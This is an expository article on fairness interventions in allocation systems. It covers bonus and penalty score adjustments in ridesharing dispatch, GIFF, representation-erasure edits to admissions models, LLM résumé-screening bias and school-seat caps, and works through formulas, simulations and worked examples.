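In *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh propose a small change to the scores. They group passengers by where their trips start and end. Let *z* be a group's service rate, meaning the fraction of its past requests that the company served, and let *z̄* be the average of these rates over all *n* groups. Inequality between the groups is the variance of the rates:

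variance = (1/*n*) × Σ(*z* − *z̄*)².

If one group's rate rises by a small amount ε, the variance changes by about −(2/*n*) × (*z̄* − *z*) × ε. Serving a group with a below-average rate therefore reduces inequality, and the reduction is proportional to how far below average the group is. Serving a group with an above-average rate increases inequality in the same way. The dispatcher can take account of this by adding a term to each score, with all the constants folded into one number, β:

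adjusted score = score + β × (*z̄* − *z*).

This is the Simple Incentives rule, and β is its intervention strength. A trip with several passengers gets one such term per passenger. The company can change β at any time without retraining the model that estimates future earnings.

The derivation assumes that every ride raises its group's service rate by the same amount. But one ride raises the rate much more for a group with 20 past requests than for a group with 2,000, so the rule gives small groups less weight than strictly minimising variance would.

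The version for drivers is similar. The dispatcher adds δ × (*z̄* − *z*) × (value of the trip) to the score, where *z* is a driver's income so far as a fraction of the top earner's. Equal service rates for passengers and equal revenue for drivers were also the leading definitions of fairness among participants in Kumar's user study.

### Full, bonus-only and penalty-only rules

The full rule gives under-served groups a bonus and well-served groups a penalty. Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh thought that penalties might be controversial in some applications, so they also propose a bonus-only version, SI(+), which replaces any negative term with zero. The penalty-only version is its mirror image and replaces any positive term with zero:

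- **Full:** β × (*z̄* − *z*)
- **Bonus-only:** β × max(*z̄* − *z*, 0)
- **Penalty-only:** β × min(*z̄* − *z*, 0)

Suppose one vehicle can take a request from the centre, the suburb or an area in between. The average service rate is 0.7 and β is 2.

| | Service rate | Score | Full | Bonus-only | Penalty-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.9 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
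| Suburb | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| The vehicle serves | | Centre | Suburb | Centre | Middle |

The vehicle serves the centre in the baseline and with bonuses only, the suburb with the full rule, and the middle area with penalties only. Penalties and bonuses had the same effect for a college with two groups and no empty seats, but their effects differ here, where there is a third group.

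The choice also depends on β. With the full rule, the vehicle switches from the centre to the middle area when β passes 0.5, and to the suburb when β passes 1.75. With bonuses only, it switches directly from the centre to the suburb at 2.25. With penalties only, it switches to the middle area at 0.5 and stays there however large β becomes, because a penalty on the centre does not make the suburb more attractive relative to the middle area.

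Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh prove a guarantee for the full rule when each vehicle accepts at most one request per round. If a request from the worst-served group goes unserved while a vehicle that could have taken it serves another group, a large enough β raises the worst-served group's service rate above what the baseline would give it in that round. The guarantee does not extend to penalty-only rules, because in this example no value of β gets the suburban passenger a ride while the request from the middle area is available.

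Penalties can also leave passengers without a ride even when a vehicle is free. If the only request within reach comes from the centre, its adjusted score under the full or penalty-only rule is 1.3 − 0.2β. When β exceeds 6.5, this score is negative and the vehicle stays empty. With bonuses only, the score remains 1.3 and the vehicle takes the passenger.

The penalty is more likely to block shared rides. Suppose a detour means that adding a second passenger from the centre raises a trip's score by only 0.3. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.4, so the seat stays empty.

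Each refusal lowers the centre's service rate and so shrinks the penalty, which limits further refusals. If the average stays at 0.7 and β is 13, vehicles start accepting lone requests from the centre again once its rate falls to 0.8. By then, worse service in the centre has narrowed the gap, possibly without any gain for the suburb.

### How efficiency can rise

Within a single round, the baseline already has the highest total score, so no fairness rule can raise it. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *DECAF*, a paper on teaching allocation systems to be fair, prove a stronger result for the case where the estimates of benefit and fairness are exact. Let *U* be the total benefit of an assignment, *F* its effect on fairness and η the weight on fairness. Suppose the dispatcher chooses assignment A at weight η and assignment B at a higher weight η′. Then

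*U*(A) + η*F*(A) ≥ *U*(B) + η*F*(B), and
*U*(B) + η′*F*(B) ≥ *U*(A) + η′*F*(A).

Adding the two inequalities gives *F*(B) ≥ *F*(A), and the first inequality then gives *U*(B) ≤ *U*(A). A higher weight on fairness can therefore make the round fairer but never more efficient.

But a company cares about the number of rides over the whole day, and maximising the score in each round doesn't necessarily maximise that number. Later requests are unknown in each round, so the dispatcher relies on estimates of future earnings, which can be wrong. As Kumar and Yeoh note, systems of this kind make the estimates for each vehicle separately, without accounting for what the other vehicles are about to do. If ten vehicles head for the centre, all ten scores may include earnings from the same future passengers.

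The table below shows the effect of one such error in the three-request example, still at β = 2. Each number is the true value of the request the vehicle serves, including the effect on later rides.

| True values | Baseline (centre) | Full (suburb) | Bonus-only (centre) | Penalty-only (middle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All as estimated | 1.30 | 0.85 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Suburb worth 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
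| Centre worth 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

If every estimate is correct, no rule improves on the baseline. If the dispatcher undervalues the suburb, perhaps because it doesn't count passengers who will want a ride back, the full rule serves more people and reduces inequality. The bonus-only rule would do the same if β were above 2.25. If the dispatcher overvalues the centre because too many vehicles are going there, the penalty-only rule improves both outcomes and the full rule overcorrects. As in admissions, the better intervention is the one that corrects the inaccurate scores.

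### A simulated day in Manhattan

Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh tested their rules on 24 hours of demand from New York's yellow-taxi records, with 1,000 simulated vehicles in Manhattan. They divided the island into 10 areas and grouped passengers by origin and destination, which gave 100 groups. Passengers waited at most 300 seconds. The dispatcher assigned requests in one-minute rounds and dropped any that it could not assign in that round. Every request was worth 1, so efficiency was the share of requests served.

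They measured fairness in two ways for each side of the market. One was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The other was the lowest service rate of any group for passengers, and the lowest individual income for drivers.

The first experiment added the incentives to four existing dispatch methods. One accounted for only the current round, another used passengers' delays to estimate future value, and a third, NeurADP, used a neural network to estimate it. For each method, Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh looked for the fairest result that kept at least 95% of the original service rate. Fairness improved substantially for both passengers and drivers, with little loss of service.

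Only the fourth method, in which each vehicle chooses its own requests without a central dispatcher, was unaffected by driver incentives. A low-earning driver gets the same bonus on every request, so the bonus doesn't change which request the driver ranks first. It matters only if the method compares drivers and gives low earners priority.

Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh also compared their rules with FairNN, an earlier method that trains the neural network itself to reduce inequality. FairNN needs retraining whenever the company changes the weight on fairness. It did better than the full passenger rule when service rates were low, around 65%. The bonus-only rule matched FairNN's fairness while serving many more passengers.

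The bonus-only rules also offered better trade-offs than the full rules for both passengers and drivers. Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh attribute this to not penalizing groups that the company can serve efficiently. The full rules reached greater fairness at the extreme, but with a larger loss of service.

The last experiment applied passenger and driver incentives together, in both full and bonus-only versions. It covered 175 combinations of rules and strengths, with β and δ spaced logarithmically between 0.5 and 20. Of these, 15 did better than NeurADP alone on the service rate and all four fairness measures, a joint-improvement share of 8.6%. In all 15, both β and δ were at most 2.

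The paper also reports that 41 combinations beat NeurADP on four of the five measures. This count is harder to interpret because some of the 41 may have improved all the fairness measures while serving fewer passengers, which would not be a joint improvement.

The 15 successes are encouraging because NeurADP is a very strong baseline, but they come from one simulated day. Weak incentives change few assignments, so the service rate stays close to the baseline and may slightly exceed it by luck. A company would want the same settings to succeed on other days before relying on them.

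Taxi records also omit people who tried and failed to find a taxi, including some whom the incentives should help, so the simulation probably understates demand in badly served places. It holds demand fixed, which rules out the feedback loop that Kumar describes. If better service brought in new passengers, the efficiency gain could be larger than in the simulation. The driver results assume that every driver works all 24 hours, so they do not show how the rule would treat someone who earns less because they choose to work fewer hours.

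### When idle vehicles can move

A more recent experiment gives a better idea of where the efficiency gains come from. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *RideSkill*, tested a dispatcher whose scoring programs a large language model had written in advance. Their fairness rule multiplies a driver's scores by

exp(−ρ × *z*),

where ρ is the intervention strength and *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the driver's income exceeds the fleet average. At ρ = 0.5, the multiplier is about 1.65 for a driver one standard deviation below the average and 0.61 for a driver one standard deviation above it. The rule therefore combines bonuses with penalties.

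Zhao and colleagues ran the sweep twice on New York trip data, averaging the results over five late-afternoon and evening scenarios with fleets of 800 to 1,200 vehicles. In one version, idle vehicles stayed where they were. In the other, a separate program moved them towards areas with more predicted requests, one vehicle at a time so that they would not all go to the same place. In the table below, reward is the platform's own measure of efficiency, and spread is the standard deviation of orders per vehicle.

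| ρ | Reward, vehicles stay | Spread, vehicles stay | Reward, vehicles move | Spread, vehicles move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 9,328 | 1.84 | 9,470 | 1.66 |
| 0.25 | 9,361 | 1.64 | 9,412 | 1.63 |
| 0.50 | 9,380 | 1.67 | 9,371 | 1.72 |
| 0.75 | 9,368 | 1.69 | 9,366 | 1.73 |
| 1.00 | 9,363 | 1.75 | 9,306 | 1.85 |

When idle vehicles stayed put, all four strengths of the bonuses and penalties were joint improvements. Reward rose by at most 0.6%, and the share of requests served rose from 85.0% to as much as 85.9%. When idle vehicles could move, none of the strengths was a joint improvement, because all four lowered the reward. At strengths of 0.50 and above, the orders were also less evenly spread than in the baseline.

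Zhao and colleagues explain that idle vehicles tend to have low incomes, so moving them to busy areas already helps their drivers. This suggests that the fairness rule raised efficiency in the first version because it put idle vehicles to work. Once another program did that, there was less waste left for the fairness rule to remove. Moving the vehicles without a fairness rule also worked better than using the rule alone. It produced a higher reward and a smaller spread than the rule did at ρ = 0.50, the setting where the rule's reward was highest.

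Zhao and colleagues point out that some platforms can't tell their drivers where to wait. The fairness rule may still be useful to these platforms, but its best strength depends on what they want to equalise. Without repositioning, the number of orders was most even at ρ = 0.25, but the distance vehicles travelled became steadily more even up to ρ = 1.

### Adjusting for who is already well off

Simple Incentives uses formulas designed for ridesharing and for one measure of inequality. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, propose a more general method, GIFF, which works with many measures of fairness. GIFF starts from *Q*, an existing estimate of how much a person would gain over time from an action, such as taking a request. It then calculates the action's fairness gain, which is how much fairer the distribution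 would be if that person's total rose by *Q* and everyone else's stayed the same.

The fairness gain alone can give well-off people a reason to take more. Under many measures of fairness, an increase in anyone's total counts as an improvement, even if the person is already ahead. GIFF therefore adds a correction that compares the person with others who could use the same resource:

correction = (own fairness gain − average fairness gain if someone else took it) × (*Q* − *Q* of the person's worst option).

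The adjusted value of the action is

(1 − β) × *Q* + β × (fairness gain + *w* × correction),

where β runs from 0 to 1 and *w* sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose one driver has had 10 rides and another has had 2, and both could take a request worth one ride. If fairness is the sum of the logarithms of their totals, it rises by ln(11/10) = 0.095 when the first driver takes the request and by ln(3/2) = 0.405 when the second does. The first driver's correction is therefore a penalty, 0.095 − 0.405 = −0.31, and the second driver's is a bonus of +0.31. At β = 1, the value of the request to the first driver is 0.095 − 0.31*w*. This is negative once *w* exceeds about 0.31, so by this measure the first driver does better not to take the request.

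Kumar and Yeoh compared GIFF with Simple Incentives using 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan between 8 a.m. and noon. They measured fairness by the variance in service rates across passenger groups, or in trip counts across drivers. GIFF offered better trade-offs between fairness and efficiency than the full Simple Incentives rule for both passengers and drivers. For passengers, SI(+) did slightly better than GIFF, and a bonus-only version of GIFF matched SI(+).

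At high β, SI(+) made drivers less equal than they were with no intervention, raising the variance in their trips above the baseline. GIFF continued to reduce the variance as its own weight on fairness increased. In the 2023 experiments, fairness had improved as the bonuses for drivers grew stronger, but those tests covered a full day and used different measures of inequality.

Part of the explanation may be that SI(+) treats all above-average drivers the same. Suppose average income is 0.6 of the top earner's and δ is 20. Drivers at 0.61 and 0.95 both get no adjustment under SI(+), whereas the full rule subtracts 0.2 per request from the first and 7 from the second. Without a penalty, a driver who is far ahead can keep pulling away from those only slightly above average. Kumar and Yeoh did not test this explanation.

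In a single round with accurate estimates, raising β provably never reduces the sum of the individual fairness gains. For several common fairness measures, including variance, the true improvement in fairness is at least as large as that sum. These results do not imply that efficiency will rise.

### Homelessness services

Kumar and Yeoh also tested GIFF on records of 13,940 households that had sought help with homelessness. An existing statistical model had estimated each household's probability of becoming homeless again after each of four kinds of help. There were 6,202 places in prevention programmes, 4,441 in emergency shelters, 2,451 in transitional housing and 846 in rapid rehousing, one for each household. The simulation assigned households in 30-day batches.

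Kumar and Yeoh ran the experiment 38 times, grouping the households by a different feature each time, such as race, family size or disability. They measured inequality by the Gini coefficient of the groups' average probabilities of returning to homelessness. For 90% of the features, GIFF could reduce this coefficient by 60%. GIFF was also more reliable than SI-X, an adaptation of Simple Incentives that they built for comparison. SI-X did very badly on some features.

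SI-X shows a danger of trying to equalise outcomes by reducing variance. It adds to the score of each kind of help

β × (overall average − group's average) × (household's probability − group's average),

where all three quantities are probabilities of returning to homelessness. Suppose the overall average is 0.30, a better-off group's average is 0.20, and one option would give a household in that group a probability of 0.25. The added term is then β × 0.10 × 0.05, which is positive. The formula therefore makes an option more attractive when it is worse than usual for a household in a better-off group. Kumar and Yeoh describe SI-X as discouraging such assignments, but the formula has the opposite sign. Placing that household badly does reduce the gap between groups, though it helps no one unless the better place goes to somebody who needs it more.

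Measured by the estimated probabilities, no setting in this experiment could have improved both fairness and efficiency. The baseline assigns each batch to minimise the expected number of households that become homeless again. Assignments in one batch don't affect who arrives or how many places are available in later ones, so minimising this number in every batch also minimises the total. In ridesharing, by contrast, today's assignments determine where the vehicles are later. Efficiency in the homelessness system could still rise in practice if the estimates were wrong for some households, but the experiment can't detect this because it uses the same estimates to assign places and judge the results.

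### Sharing one job

The correction for well-off people matters most when someone has to give up a resource before anyone else can use it. Kumar and Yeoh illustrate this with four simulated workers who compete for one job over 100 steps. Whoever holds the job earns 1 per step. The holder must leave before another worker can take the job, and nobody earns anything during the step in which the holder leaves.

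If one worker keeps the job throughout, that worker gets all 100 paid steps and the other three get none. If the workers swap constantly, handovers take up half of the steps, and the workers share the remaining 50 equally. The best equal division gives each worker a single block of 24 paid steps, for a total of 96.

Without the correction, two of the fairness measures that Kumar and Yeoh tested always count another paid step as a fairness gain, so the worker holding the job never has a reason to leave and keeps it even when all the weight is on fairness. With the correction, a search over β and *w* found policies close to the best equal division. A correction weight of about 0.1 was enough for one measure, while the effect became noticeable at about 0.3 for the other.

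In the earlier *DECAF* paper, Kumar and Yeoh trained workers to consider long-term fairness in a version of the same task. Their three training methods reached totals between 95.8 and 96.3, and the worst-off worker earned about 22. A competing method reached 99.9 but left at least one worker with nothing.

None of these results improves both fairness and the total compared with a single worker keeping the job, because that already produces the highest possible total, 100. Fairness reduces the total by 4%. The reduction is much larger in another task in the *DECAF* paper, where five recipients produce 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 from each unit of a resource. Dividing the units equally produces an average of 0.6 per unit, 40% less than giving them all to the most productive recipient.

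### What is known about penalties alone

No published study appears to test penalty-only rules in ridesharing or similar dispatch systems. Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh tested the full rule and the bonus-only rule, as did later work by Kumar and Yeoh. Zhao and colleagues used a rule that always combines penalties for high earners with bonuses for low earners.

The existing comparisons give some indirect evidence about a penalty-only rule. In the Manhattan experiments, the full passenger rule led to much lower service rates than the bonus-only rule, which suggests that penalties reduce service more than bonuses do. The highest levels of fairness also required penalties, and bonuses alone eventually made drivers less equal in the four-hour test. A penalty-only rule might therefore reduce inequality by holding back the best-off people, but it would serve considerably fewer rides.

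That prediction could easily be wrong, because the effect of penalties depends on what accompanies them. In the three-request example, the full rule sends the vehicle to the suburb, while penalties alone send it to the middle area, which loses less efficiency than the suburb if the estimates are correct. If vehicles are crowding into the centre, a small penalty there could even increase the number of rides. A direct test would be easy to run, because Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh have published their code and the penalty-only version differs from SI(+) only in keeping the negative terms instead of the positive ones.

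## Editing an admissions model's scores after training

A college or dispatcher that knows each person's group can add a penalty or bonus to their score. Many matching systems get their scores from a trained model that has picked up group differences from its data. The model turns each applicant and each school into a list of numbers, called a representation, and scores a pair by combining the two lists. To weaken the influence of group membership without retraining the model, Singh and Prasad edit the applicants' representations, recompute the scores and run deferred acceptance again.

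The edit first rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction *û* along which the averages of the two groups differ, and removes a fraction γ of each applicant's position along it:

*x*′ = *x* − γ (*x* · *û*) *û*.

Here *x* is the rescaled representation, *û* has length 1, and *x* · *û* is the applicant's position along *û*. The last step undoes the rescaling. At γ = 1, the two groups have the same average representation. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced this way of removing a concept completely and proved that no linear classifier can detect group membership if and only if the groups' averages are equal.

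Suppose a model describes each applicant by one number for grades and one for polish, and every school adds the two. This example ignores the rescaling. Group A averages 2 on polish and group B averages −2, so *û* points along polish. Amir, from group A, has 5 for grades and 2 for polish. Bea, from group B, has 6 for grades and −2 for polish.

| γ | Amir's score | Bea's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 |
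| 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |

The edit lowers Amir's score and raises Bea's, and she overtakes him once γ passes 0.75. As in the two worlds of the college example, the scores are not enough to determine whether the swap raises efficiency, because that depends on whether polish reflects expensive coaching or a skill that students need.

### Gap, welfare, surplus and the three verdicts

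Singh and Prasad's markets have as many places as applicants. Each place takes one person, everyone gets a place, and the places differ in quality. The measures are:

- **Gap:** the difference between the two groups in the average quality of the places they get.
- **Welfare:** the average true benefit across all applicants, which is the measure of efficiency.
- **Surplus:** welfare minus the average welfare of a random matching.

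In most of these markets, an applicant's benefit is merit multiplied by the quality of the place. If two applicants have merits of 7 and 4 and two places have qualities of 3 and 1, giving the better place to the stronger applicant produces a total benefit of 21 + 4 = 25, while the reverse produces 7 + 12 = 19. The difference of 6 is the gap in merit times the gap in quality, (7 − 4) × (3 − 1). Swapping two people of equal merit therefore leaves the total unchanged, and the loss from moving a weaker applicant into the better place grows with the gap in merit. Under this measure, total benefit is highest when the strongest applicants go to the best schools. If weaker students gained more from a good school than stronger students did, giving them the better places would raise efficiency.

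The total quality of the places is fixed, so whenever one applicant moves up, another moves down. An edit can be a joint improvement in these markets, but not a Pareto improvement.

Singh and Prasad test the edit at a range of strengths before anyone uses it, then give the market one of three verdicts. The verdict is OUT-OF-SCOPE if discordance, the share of applicant pairs that the schools do not all rank in the same order, exceeds 55% at any tested strength. Otherwise, the verdict is PASS if some strength closes at least 40% of the gap and keeps at least 90% of the surplus, and KILL if none does. After a PASS, they use the weakest edit that meets both targets.

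A PASS does not require a joint improvement, because an edit can lose up to 10% of the surplus and still pass. Suppose welfare is 100 under the baseline and 60 under a random matching, so the surplus is 40. An edit that lowers welfare to 97 keeps 37 of the 40, or 92.5%, and can pass even though efficiency has fallen. An edit that lowers welfare to 95 keeps only 87.5% and fails.

### Simulated markets with biased and accurate scores

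Singh and Prasad compared two kinds of simulated market, with 30 markets of each kind and 400 applicants in each market. In the high-bias markets, the representations had a strong component that depended on group membership but had no bearing on true benefit, and merit was almost unrelated to group. In the merit-linked markets, the bias was slight and merit differed substantially between the groups.

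They also tried four other corrections. Group score standardisation gives both groups the same average and the same spread:

new score = overall average + overall spread × (score − group average) ÷ group spread,

where spread is the standard deviation. Repeated projection trains a classifier to detect the group, removes the direction it uses, and starts again. Adversarial removal searches for the direction to erase by playing the edit against a classifier. The midrange bonus moves disadvantaged applicants with scores near the overall median halfway towards the advantaged group's average.

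| Correction | Gap closed, high bias | Welfare change, high bias | Gap closed, merit-linked | Welfare change, merit-linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Prasad's edit | 61.1% | +2.4% | 85.6% (8 markets) | −5.0% (8 markets) |
| Group standardisation | 97.0% | +1.2% | 98.0% | −3.1% |
| Repeated projection | 69.9% | +2.5% | 6.3% | +0.1% |
| Adversarial removal | 36.5% | +1.7% | 47.1% | −12.2% |
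| Midrange bonus | 5.5% | −1.8% | 25.3% | −1.0% |

When bias was high, four of the five corrections improved both fairness and efficiency on average. The edit got a PASS in all 30 markets, at an average strength of 0.89. Standardisation, which needs only each group's average and spread, closed far more of the gap than the edit but raised welfare by half as much. The smaller welfare gain may be partly because merit was still slightly related to group, and standardisation removes genuine differences along with the bias. The comparison covers only one setting of each method. Singh and Prasad used the weakest edit that met their targets, but ran the other corrections at full strength and simplified all of them except repeated projection.

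The midrange bonus is the only correction here that raises one group's scores and leaves the other's unchanged, and it lowered welfare even when the scores were heavily biased. This is probably because it helps only people near the median. Someone just below the top of the eligible band can pass a stronger member of the same group who is just above it. A bonus for the whole group, like the one in the college example, would keep the group's members in the same order.

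In the merit-linked markets, no correction closed more than 7% of the gap without lowering welfare. The figures for the edit come from only eight markets, all with a KILL verdict, because the other 22 were out of scope. The other rows average all 30 markets, so the 5.0% and 3.1% losses are not evidence that standardisation lowers welfare less. The number out of scope also depends on market size, because it is harder for every school to agree on a pair when there are more applicants and schools. With 200 applicants, all ten merit-linked markets that Singh and Prasad tested were in scope and received a KILL verdict.

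The verdicts matched the expected answer in all 30 markets of a separate test, ten from each of these regimes and ten in which schools had unrelated preferences. However, these were clear-cut cases. None of the 20 markets that should have failed got a PASS, but with so few markets, the true rate of wrong passes could be as high as 16%.

The edit has a practical advantage over standardisation, which requires every applicant's group label. The edit uses group labels only to find *û* and then applies one formula to everybody. The edit works less well when few labels are available. In Singh and Prasad's test, the estimated direction was about 14 degrees off with half of the labels, 37 degrees off with a tenth and 63 degrees off with 1%.

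An American job-referral system once converted each applicant's test score into a percentile within their group (black, Hispanic or other). The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* reviewed the practice, and Congress banned it in 1991.

A model that passes the test can still encode group membership. After edits that had earned a PASS, a linear classifier could still separate the two groups perfectly, because a partial edit shrinks the difference between the groups' averages without removing it. Even full removal protects only against linear classifiers. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, note that existing methods leave information that nonlinear classifiers can recover.

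### How often full removal lowered welfare

To see what happens between the two extremes, Singh and Prasad generated 245 markets, combining seven levels of bias with seven levels of the link between group and merit. They applied the edit at full strength to each. Welfare fell in 102 markets, or 42%, and stayed the same or rose in the other 143.

The 58% figure counts markets at one strength, not strengths in a sweep, so it is not a joint-improvement share. It also doesn't account for whether the gap narrowed, and some of the 143 markets may have had no change in welfare. The proportion depends on the grid, and including more markets with a strong link between group and merit would probably have produced more losses. Singh and Prasad swept the strength in other experiments, but they report the result at the chosen strength instead of counting how many strengths improved both measures.

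The losses were larger in markets with more entanglement, Singh and Prasad's term for the overlap between the direction the edit removes and the direction of true merit. Entanglement is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same direction. In the example of Amir and Bea, it is 0 if merit depends only on grades and about 0.71 if merit is the sum of grades and polish. Across the 245 markets, the rank correlation between entanglement and welfare loss was 0.78. Among the markets that lost welfare, doubling the entanglement was associated with a loss about 1.7 times as large.

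A medical example shows why removing an entangled direction does harm. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chest X-rays in which about 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of patients without a tube. Suppose a diagnostic score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for everyone else. It averages 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among the rest. Hiding the tube from every linear classifier requires these two averages to be equal. If a collapsed lung still adds 1 point to the score, a patient with a tube must score 0.77 points lower than a patient with the same diagnosis but no tube.

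When groups of applicants differ in merit, an admissions edit that equalizes their average scores likewise has to score members of the stronger group below equally able members of the other. He and colleagues predicted the resulting loss of accuracy from statistics available before the edit, and their predictions tracked the actual losses across 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs. With the X-rays, they avoided most of the loss by removing only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. A college could do the same by comparing applicants of equal merit, but it would first need to know their merit.

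Singh and Prasad also prove limits on how much an edit can change welfare if all schools rank applicants in the same order, both before and after the edit. The tightest limit assumes that differences in quality between neighbouring places are unrelated to where applicants change rank. With probability at least 1 − η,

change in welfare ≤ (*M* ÷ *n*) × [*D* × *g* + √(σ² ÷ η)].

Here *n* is the number of applicants, *D* is the total number of ranks they move, and *g* is the average difference in quality between neighbouring places. *M* is the most that a unit of quality is worth to anyone, and σ² is larger when the movements and quality differences are more uneven. No edit exceeded this limit in 60 simulated markets that met the ranking condition exactly. The limit covers gains as well as losses, so a college can use it to check that an edit will change little, but not to predict whether efficiency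 will rise. In 13% to 31% of the tests, depending on the regime, the limit was wider than the range between the best and worst possible matchings, so it did not exclude any possible outcome.

### Law schools, a Brazilian exam and speed dating

Singh and Prasad then built three more markets from real records. One used law-school applicants' admission test scores and race. Another used scores from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and applicants' race or colour. The third used ratings from a speed-dating experiment, with men in place of schools and women grouped by race.

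They generated 30 versions of each market and represented the participants in three ways. The simplest was a matrix factorisation, a standard calculation that summarises a table of scores without training a neural network. It gave these results:

| Market | Average entanglement | PASS | KILL | OUT-OF-SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 0.98 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Brazilian exam | 0.96 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
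| Speed dating | 0.34 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Entanglement was nearly the same in the law-school and exam markets, but the verdicts were very different. The correlation in the 245 simulated markets was for full removal of the direction, while a PASS requires closing only 40% of the gap, and a partial edit can do little harm even when full removal would do a lot. In the exam markets that passed, the average edit strength was 0.56.

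Entanglement is also only one part of what determines how far an edit moves applicants' scores. Singh and Prasad show that no score changes by more than

γ × *c* × [*e* × *A* + √(1 − *e*²) × *B*],

where *e* is entanglement and *c* is how much the schools' shared ranking depends on the removed direction. *A* and *B* are the largest distances of any applicant from zero along the direction of merit and away from it. If *c* is zero, the edit reorders nobody, however high the entanglement. If *e* is zero but *c* and *B* are large, the edit can still reorder applicants who differ in merit. Singh and Prasad therefore report entanglement alongside the verdict but don't use it to decide.

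The law-school and exam markets could hardly have shown fairness and efficiency improving together, because Singh and Prasad defined true merit as the test score itself. The model received the true benefit of every pairing plus a little random noise, so the baseline was probably already close to the most efficient matching. A PASS there shows that the edit sacrificed little efficiency by this measure. If the real tests understate some applicants' abilities, the same edit might raise efficiency, but that gain wouldn't be visible in these data. The schools were also invented, with qualities drawn at random between 0.5 and 2.

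The speed-dating market used real ratings from both sides, but on average 95% were missing because each person met only a few of the others. Singh and Prasad filled the gaps with estimates based on how generous each rater was and how highly others rated each person. Most of the "true" benefits in this market are therefore estimates too.

With two kinds of trained neural network, every version of all three markets was out of scope. Discordance averaged at least 99%, meaning that for almost every pair of applicants, at least one school disagreed with the others. The training method may be responsible, because it taught the networks to rank schools correctly for each applicant but never compared two applicants for the same school. Networks of this kind are common in recommendation systems, so the test may not apply to many of the models that companies use. An OUT-OF-SCOPE verdict means only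 that the market lacks the shared ranking that the test requires, not that the edit would do harm.

Even the markets that Singh and Prasad's proofs apply to are simpler than most admissions systems, because the proofs do not cover schools with several places, applicants who go unmatched or applicants who list only some schools. The verdicts also require an estimate of each applicant's true benefit from each place, and a college would have to get that estimate from a source other than the scores it suspects of bias.

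### Models trained on biased decisions

Similar edits can work inside much larger models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen résumés and found differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Instructions not to discriminate did not prevent this once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. They then moved each résumé's internal representation to the midpoint between the two groups, which brought the differences below 2.5 points. Scores on a general knowledge test barely fell for some models and fell by up to 3.7% for others. But Karvonen and Marks did not measure whether the models chose better candidates, so we can't tell from their results how the edit affected efficiency.

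In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured both using 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions staff's scores, which run from 4 to 20, as true merit. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of *b* points, with *b* between 0 and 2.5, and trained a model to predict the altered scores from the text of the applications. The hypothetical college admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions.

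As *b* increased, women's share of the class and the class's average true merit both fell. At 2.5 points, the model admitted almost no women. Isley and colleagues had left gender out of the data, but another model could identify it almost perfectly from the text. Replacing names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender made this harder, but given a random man and a random woman, that model could still tell which was which 81% of the time.

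Making every feature of the text uncorrelated with gender is close to Singh and Prasad's edit at full strength. Isley and colleagues prove that if the features contain no information about gender, the admitted class must have the same share of women as the applicant pool. This constraint penalises whichever group has more of the strongest applicants. In their experiment, the method admitted a weaker class than an alternative that chose the features more carefully from the start.

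For that alternative, Isley and colleagues worked with admissions staff to list 396 relevant measures, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations, and used a language model to extract them from each application. A model trained on these measures admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest true merit, as defined by the staff's scores, at every level of bias. It had little information about gender, so it could not easily learn to favour men. When Isley and colleagues instead judged merit by first-year grades in quantitative courses, using the 396 measures again selected stronger students than using the full text did.

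The method failed when the bias involved an attribute on the list. Isley and colleagues raised the scores of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. The model still admitted more women than the one trained on the full text, but it learned to overvalue those degrees. As the bias grew, the classes it admitted became weaker, eventually falling below those admitted by the full-text model.

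## School places: caps on the majority and reserved seats

A school district can cap the number of majority students at a school or reserve some of its seats for minority students. Neither policy changes how the school ranks its applicants, as a penalty or bonus would. A cap keeps majority students out of the remaining seats even if no minority student wants them, but a reserved seat goes to a majority student if no minority student claims it.

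Suppose East School has two seats and West School has one. Max and Nora are majority students who prefer East. Oli is a minority student who prefers West. East ranks the students Max, Nora, Oli, and West ranks them Nora, Oli, Max. Deferred acceptance gives all three their first choice.

Now suppose the district allows East only one majority student. East keeps Max and rejects Nora, who applies to West. West ranks her above Oli and rejects him, so he takes the open seat at East. Nora and Oli both end up with their second choice, Max stays at East, and nobody gains.

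If East reserves one seat for minority students instead, nothing changes. Oli applies to West first and gets in, so he never claims the reserved seat, and East gives it to Nora.

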